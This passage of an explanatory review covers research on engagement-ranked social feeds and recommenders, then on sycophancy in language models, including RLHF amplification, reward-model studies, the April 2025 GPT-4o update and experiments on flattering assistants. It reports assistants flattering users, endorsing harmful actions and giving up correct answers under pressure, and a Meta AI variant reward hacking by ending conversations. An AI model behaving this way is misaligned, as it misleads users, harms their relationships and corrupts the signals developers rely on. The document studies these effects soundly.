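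These people wanted to be paid to give up something that was making them feel slightly worse. That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep scrolling after it has stopped benefiting them. But people also use Facebook to organise events or keep up with distant relatives, and they might reasonably accept a little more anxiety for that.

The experiment provides little evidence about ranking in particular, since people who deactivated lost their friends' photos and their groups along with the algorithm. Phone data showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. If those apps also rank by engagement, the experiment understates what people would gain from avoiding such ranking altogether.

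There is also evidence that social media can do harm without a ranking algorithm. Allcott and colleagues cite research finding that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a feed optimized for engagement couldn't have caused the harm. Students may instead have been hurt by comparing themselves unfavorably with their classmates.

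### What happens when the algorithm is switched off?

Experiments that keep people on a platform and change only the feed are better evidence about ranking. During the same 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Researchers also found no effect on polarization in related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources.

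*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for these null results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

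Turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off for people who were used to it did not significantly change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had introduced people to accounts, especially those of conservative activists, that they kept following and so still saw in the chronological feed. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

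If this explanation is right, the 2020 experiments showed that removing an algorithm has little effect on people who have used it for years, but they couldn't rule out an earlier effect.

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being from turning the algorithm on or off. Their estimates were 0.033 standard deviations worse from turning it on and 0.010 worse from turning it off. The algorithm held people's attention better without measurably changing their life satisfaction, although that may be too broad a measure to register a change of feed within seven weeks. The shift in political views is harder to classify, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. An algorithm that moved users in a liberal direction would raise the same question. The shift seems troubling because users had asked for posts that would interest them, and probably not for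 a change in their politics.

### Changing which posts people see

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and changed what it delivers. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; results published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that sent people's X feeds to a language model for scoring as the feeds loaded. The model looked for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged any political post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

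The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. The extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added about eleven a day for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger while scrolling by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions when they asked again after the experiment.

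Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate political posts, though both got more than other posts. This is somewhat at odds with the common view that platforms profit from hostility, but the evidence is mixed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites another field experiment as evidence that toxic content does increase engagement.

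Stray and colleagues also ran the largest and longest test so far of alternative rankings. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. The first two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. The third added news from credible sources. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced some with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would find valuable.

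The researchers combined the five groups and compared them with the control group:

| Outcome | Effect of the alternative rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Affective polarization | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Well-being | No significant effect |
| Users' experience of the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations worse |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day less |
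| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |

The well-being results show no gains from any of these alternatives. If engagement ranking left people much worse off than they needed to be, we might expect some of the alternatives to make them happier. Users' experience got slightly worse, mainly among people whose feeds contained extra news or challenges to stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones that people valued. A feed can therefore be somewhat better for society while giving its users a somewhat worse experience.

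The increase on X is also surprising because the theorems about proxies mostly assume a system that has already pushed its measure as high as possible. If that were true here, outsiders with a browser extension shouldn't have been able to raise it further. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume platforms have already reached the best possible trade-off between business and social goals.

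A smaller experiment gave a more favourable result. In 2024, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three rankings for eight weeks around the election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing didn't significantly change. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement-based feed did.

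Brady's team built its own engagement-based feed to imitate those of large platforms, whereas Stray and colleagues tested alternatives to the real rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X. Those companies have had years to refine their feeds and may already have removed some of the posts that annoy people most. Bluesky's users also lean left, which may have affected how they felt after that election.

All these experiments probably miss part of what ranking does. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves everyone who writes posts with the same incentive to provoke. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, writers might adapt, and the effects could be several times larger or be reversed. The experiments also focus on politics, which made up only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020. We know much less about how engagement ranking affects people who mostly view other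 content, such as cooking videos.

### Did recommendations radicalize people?

The most alarming charge against recommender systems, directed mainly at YouTube, was that they led ordinary viewers to extremist material one video at a time. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through links on other websites or through channels they already subscribed to. That suggests many of these viewers were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues also report that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what confirms their views.

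These findings make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were turning large numbers of people into extremists at the time of the research. They are weaker evidence about other periods, because companies can change their algorithms without telling anyone. Averages can also hide serious effects on a small group. If recommendations drew one viewer in ten thousand into a violent movement, a study with a few thousand participants would probably not include a single case.

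Subscriptions are also an imperfect sign of free choice. On X, the algorithm influenced which accounts people followed, and they kept following them afterwards. Similarly, someone who reaches an extreme YouTube channel through a subscription may have first found it through a recommendation. This might be rare, and the X experiment didn't measure how often it happens on YouTube, but researchers who start observing after the person has subscribed would attribute the whole effect to the viewer.

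### Better than what?

When Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommender systems weren't aligned with their users, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender replied that it was unclear what this meant. The engineer wrote that people would surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense, and asked how anyone would measure alignment beyond that. Another reader questioned even the comparison with random suggestions, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than intended.

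*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Netflix employees, models how two million Netflix users chose among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce it by 4%. In every scenario, people could still search for a title or continue a series they had already started, which may partly explain why the estimated losses are not larger.

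Critics doubt that engagement measures what is good for people, and these figures don't show that it does. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that engagement is associated with long-term satisfaction and keeping a subscription, but they decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. A Netflix experiment gives some reason to think that users do benefit. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations raised viewing by replacing poorly matched hits with less famous titles that suited viewers better. That sounds more like helping people find something good than exploiting a weakness.

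The evidence from shopping is stronger. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyzes a large randomized experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. Some customers saw products in an order tailored to them, while others saw a standard list of bestsellers. Customers with tailored rankings searched and bought more. Personalization also substantially increased estimated consumer surplus (the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it), even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit.

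This is a real gain by a measure other than clicks. Counting it as a benefit to users still assumes that people's purchases reveal what is good for them. That kind of inference is more plausible for buying a sofa than for watching a feed, because a sofa costs hundreds of dollars and most people think before they buy one, whereas one more video is free at the moment of choosing.

A system can pass the Netflix engineer's test and still serve people badly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) distinguishes two standards for recommending outings such as a trip to a restaurant, where the user gives up time and has to travel even if the meal disappoints. The first is that the recommendation should be likely to leave the person better off than doing nothing. The second is that it should come close to the best option available to them. The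 paper defines regret as the value of that best option minus the value of the recommended one.

Suppose someone has a free evening, and we could measure what each way of spending it is worth to her after subtracting the value of her time:

| Option | Value to her |
| --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | 0 |
| A film picked at random | 1 |
| The most popular film | 3 |
| The series that the recommender puts first | 5 |
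| The film she would choose with full information | 8 |
| Phoning an old friend | 9 |

The recommender beats doing nothing, random choice and the popularity list. A company that tested it against any of these would correctly report that it makes her better off. But its regret is 4, because she could have had an evening worth 9. The company and its critics could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the recommender is aligned with her.

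Tests against weak alternatives therefore tend to make recommenders look good. Comparing them with an ideal evening makes them look unfairly bad, since no friend or newspaper editor would meet that standard either. Milli and colleagues' chronological timeline is a standard between these two. It is simple and cheap to run, and Twitter already offered it, so it was disappointing that users rated a sophisticated algorithm only slightly higher overall, and lower on politics.

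The engineer also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it has a financial reason to offer something people think is worth paying for. This fairly distinguishes Netflix from a free feed funded by advertising. This incentive may not be enough, because people can keep paying for a service they would rather use less. But a monthly bill at least gives them a regular occasion to consider whether the service is worth the money.

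None of these baselines quite tests whether optimization itself does harm. To test that, researchers would need to compare an earlier, less optimized version of a feed with a later one and measure how people fare under each. Netflix made this kind of comparison with its algorithm of a decade ago, but the 4% difference was in engagement rather than how users fared. A platform could run the same experiment and survey its users about their lives, with far larger samples than outside researchers can recruit.

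## How does training on approval produce flattery?

Training can turn a small bias in how people rate an assistant's answers into a habit that affects every conversation. The usual explanation of sycophancy has three steps. People who compare answers slightly favour the agreeable ones, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the assistant write what the reward model scores highly. There is evidence for each step, but also evidence that much of the sycophancy exists before anyone rates an answer.

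### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user asks an assistant why goldfish forget everything after three seconds. The premise is false. At first, the assistant goes along with it half of the time and corrects it the other half. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer choose the agreeable one 55% of the time.

Many reward models turn such comparisons into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, combine this formula with the standard mathematical description of RLHF. For the goldfish question, the two formulas are:

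score gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

The optimization pressure, β, is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. The table shows how often the trained assistant agrees with the false claim.

| Optimization pressure β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
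| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

At β = 1, the assistant agrees exactly as often as the raters chose agreement. With more pressure, it agrees much more often than they did, because training favours the higher-scoring answer and doesn't preserve how the raters' choices were split. Similarly, in a winner-take-all election, 55% of the votes wins the whole seat.

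The last column shows that the same process can remove sycophancy if raters slightly favour corrections. The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. If it had agreed with the goldfish claim only 1% of the time, a 55% preference for agreement would raise that to 7% at β = 10. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is already confident of the facts.

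The example simplifies by giving every agreeable answer the same score. In practice scores vary, and under strong optimization pressure a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a general tendency to score corrections higher. This is the problem of heavy tails again, so raters' average preference doesn't always predict the outcome.

### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which began by showing that five assistants of the time were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user objected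 to its answer.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the ratings, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the goldfish example is realistic.

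This analysis has an important gap, because users' beliefs are often correct and an answer that matches them may simply be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the labels matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The paper applies this method to Anthropic's dataset, to votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

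The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
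| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, since it is strong where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. But they point out that a reward model trained on many cases where the user is right could learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

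The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the most worrying in the table. Voters there were judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models than having other people rate the answers, because someone whose question contains a mistake probably believes it. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture, but the conjecture matters for products like ChatGPT, where the person who clicks thumbs-up is nearly always the person who asked.

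### Do reward models and training pass the preference on?

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This partly reflects the quality of the writing, since the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts and these corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

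Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions that contained a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the assistant more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

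The net effect of training therefore depends on the mix of questions and on what else the reward model has learned. That may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized against the Claude 2 reward model. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake about a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, repeating the user's mistake became more common, as did biased feedback.

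Training can also increase approval from ordinary users. When Han and colleagues tested their assistants on live users of Meta AI, the version with a moderate weight on predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with the highest weight 28% more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The highest-weight version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, which the researchers describe as a sign of reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. They measured hearts rather than sycophancy, so the increase may partly reflect harmless warmth.

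Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", it wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. The researchers then trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that emphasized one of 20 such values, and others on instructions that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap grew with training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

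### How much sycophancy is there before anyone rates an answer?

If approval is the main cause of sycophancy, models should become sycophantic mostly when developers train them on preferences. Outsiders can't check this for commercial assistants because companies release only the finished model. A few groups publish a copy of their model after every stage: pretraining on a huge collection of text, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and training on preferences. Sometimes a further stage rewards solutions that a computer can verify as correct.

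Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on every stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the averages across the three models:

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
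| Shares the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates users and avoids challenging them | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the increase in validation came from training models to imitate examples. The largest increase late in training in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from the stage that rewards checkable solutions, which does not use anyone's approval.

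These results are strong evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of flattery, but they may understate the role of approval. Commercial assistants already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, so an open model could learn to flatter by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The models are also small, and a company that trains on feedback from hundreds of millions of users may train much harder for approval than the makers of these models did.

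The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds in 13 versions of open models. The first is moving towards somebody's claim about the answer when the question contains one. Every model does this, even straight after pretraining, and moves further if the claim comes from a professor than from someone unreliable. That is partly sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. The second kind is dropping an answer because the user objects without giving a reason or an alternative. Models fresh from pretraining mostly keep their answers in that case, but every version with further training drops them more often than the model it started from.

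This second finding seems to conflict with the 68% in the table above, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues followed a simple objection with increasingly forceful ones, including arguments and citations. Models may learn to respond to arguments during pretraining and learn to respond to mere displeasure only later.

The largest of these studies suggests that no single stage of training is responsible. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models from 10 families through 741 saved versions. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the assistant had given it, then had the user disagree. In most of the models, the tendency to give in was present before fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, it rose steeply when the developers added examples of instructions and answers late in pretraining. Later training changed the overall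 amount of sycophancy by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some models and down in others.

Fine-tuning and preference training had more effect on which questions a model gave in on than on how often it gave in. Two models built from the same pretrained base could give in equally often but on different questions, so testing one would reveal little about the other's weak spots.

### What the assistant knows about its user

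An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many products store facts about their users and insert them before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, on about 3,300 messages containing doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed asker raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

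A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the cause seems to be information about the user rather than extra text. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. It was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the users were synthetic characters with clear, consistent views, and the researchers wrote the questions to tempt a model into agreeing with each character.

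No study divides sycophancy into percentages by cause, and these figures can't be added together because they come from different models and tests. In the open models, pretraining and imitation account for most of the measured sycophancy, and preference training raises or lowers it by a few points. In finished products, a user profile can change it by more than that.

### When does agreement count as sycophancy?

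Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, doubt that researchers are measuring the right thing. They identified five methods in use, including giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?" and having a second language model grade the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, although the word describes behaviour meant to win a person's favour. They recommend that researchers who don't measure human perception use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

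They also argue that these tests can mistake legitimate personalization for sycophancy. A nurse and a ten-year-old who ask about the same medicine should get different answers, and a user who says she is a committed vegetarian should get a recipe without meat when she asks what to cook. A test that treats every adjustment to the user as a fault would penalize these answers. Tests that ask "Are you sure?" have a different problem, because reconsidering an answer is reasonable when the first one was a guess.

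The objection weakens some of the figures above more than others. Yang and colleagues' opinion test counts any agreement above 50% as sycophantic, even on questions where reasonable people differ. Huang and Cai count a changed verdict whether the new one is better or worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly answer the objection by checking whether the user's claim deserved agreement, but experts and a language model judged this, not the people receiving the answers.

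Asking users whether they were flattered would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Flattery works best on people who don't notice it, so if a user noticed none, that is only weak evidence that there was none. Researchers would also need to know how the advice turned out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

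OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each reward, but a hypothetical example shows how a new signal can make agreement score higher than correction. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.10 higher than agreement, and the thumbs-up reward scores agreement 0.20 higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, corrections score 0.07 higher overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, agreement scores 0.05 higher. Under the earlier formula, with a starting rate of 50% and β = 20, this change in weights alone would raise the rate at which the assistant agrees with a false claim from 20% to 73%.

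Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

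The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about a day.

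OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the flattery to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. They also report a more specific internal warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it.

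So the worse model did better both on the metric and with the users who tried it. This is less surprising given that the A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and product use. The company had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. Counting clicks again couldn't show whether they still tracked what was good for people, and a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on the other two measures too. Only the expert testers noticed hints of the problem. The offline tests missed it, even though they didn't depend on users' approval and some of them covered personality.

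OpenAI, whose published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, judged the new version worse, as did the users who complained. People who complain publicly are no more representative than people who click thumbs-up, and many users may have still liked the new version. OpenAI published no measure of how the update affected either group. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer can optimize for approval, receive it and still end up with a model it regards as a mistake. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the update did in the few days it was available.

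The rollback didn't fully undo the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to the late March version of ChatGPT because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

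## What does a flattering assistant do to its users?

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it published no measure of how the flattery had affected people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best experimental evidence of such effects. The researchers measured how often 11 language models side with people who ask for advice, then tested in three experiments with 2,405 participants how such advice affects people's judgement of a quarrel.

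### How often do assistants side with the user?

The researchers gave the models three sets of texts. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents.

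The models judged the author not at fault in 51% of the quarrels. When they took a clear position on the harmful statements, they endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

The most widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. The figure is a difference in percentage points, though both phrasings suggest a relative increase. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of this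 48 and the 51 and 47 above, although the harmful statements had no human answers to compare.

These percentages count only answers that explicitly took a side. An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, lists the counts for each model. They make it possible to work out what happened across all the answers to the advice requests:

| Who answered | Explicitly endorsed the user's behaviour | Explicitly declined to endorse it | Took no explicit side |
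| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as the humans and disapproved about a sixth as often. This doesn't by itself show that the models are too soft, because most of the human answers were top-rated Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a sensible friend would say. The r/AmITheAsshole result is stronger evidence, because there the models cleared people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

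### What a single conversation can change

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole. In one quarrel, a man spending Christmas at his brother's tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants read a reply telling him he had been thoughtful, and others read one telling him he had been inconsiderate. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

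The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after flattery than after criticism, on scales that go up to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +0.54 | +0.61 |
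| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, acting to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. People who discussed a real conflict rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism.

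The remaining experiment, with 801 people, used imagined conflicts again but told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposed human's advice as better and more trustworthy. Yet flattery changed their view of the quarrel about as much from either source, which suggests that labelling advice as AI-written wouldn't protect anyone. Making the tone warm or machine-like didn't change this effect either. One possible reason is that, in the real conflicts, the flattering chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one reply in ten, much less often than the critical one.

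A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings, or by whether users planned to return, would choose the one that left people less willing to reconcile. This result fits the strong form of Goodhart's law better than most of the evidence on feeds does, because the same change raised the proxy and worsened something that matters. But part of that harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, and whether the user is also worse off depends on whether she owed an apology.

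The critical chatbot makes this hard to judge. In the imagined conflicts, its reply followed the verdict of Reddit's readers, which is some reason to think it gave the better advice. For the real conflicts, the researchers chose ambiguous situations in which either side could have a case, but the critical chatbot blamed the user every time, so some of these users may have been correct to think they were in the right.

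The experiments also had no neutral condition. Suppose someone would have rated herself at 4.7 without any advice. Flattery that raised this to 5.2 and criticism that lowered it to 4.2 would produce the one-point gap in the table, but so would flattery that had no effect and criticism that lowered her rating by a full point. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users nearly as often as the flattering chatbot did. Of the two chatbots compared, then, only the flattering one resembles products that companies sell.

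All the participants were fluent English speakers in the United States, and they reported their intentions right after reading a reply or finishing one conversation. Nobody checked whether they later apologised or used the AI again. A half-point drop in willingness to apologise might be gone by the next morning, or it might grow over a year of asking a chatbot about the same marriage.

### Do people want more flattery than they already get?

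Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and the fourth kept its default behaviour. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement but remain respectful. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

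The researchers also tested the versions without human participants. The accuracy column below shows how often each version correctly answered questions about common misconceptions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The other two columns come from the policy discussions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | Discussions after which people were less confident |
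| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| Default | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 39% | 10% |

People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people think less of an assistant that tells them they are wrong.

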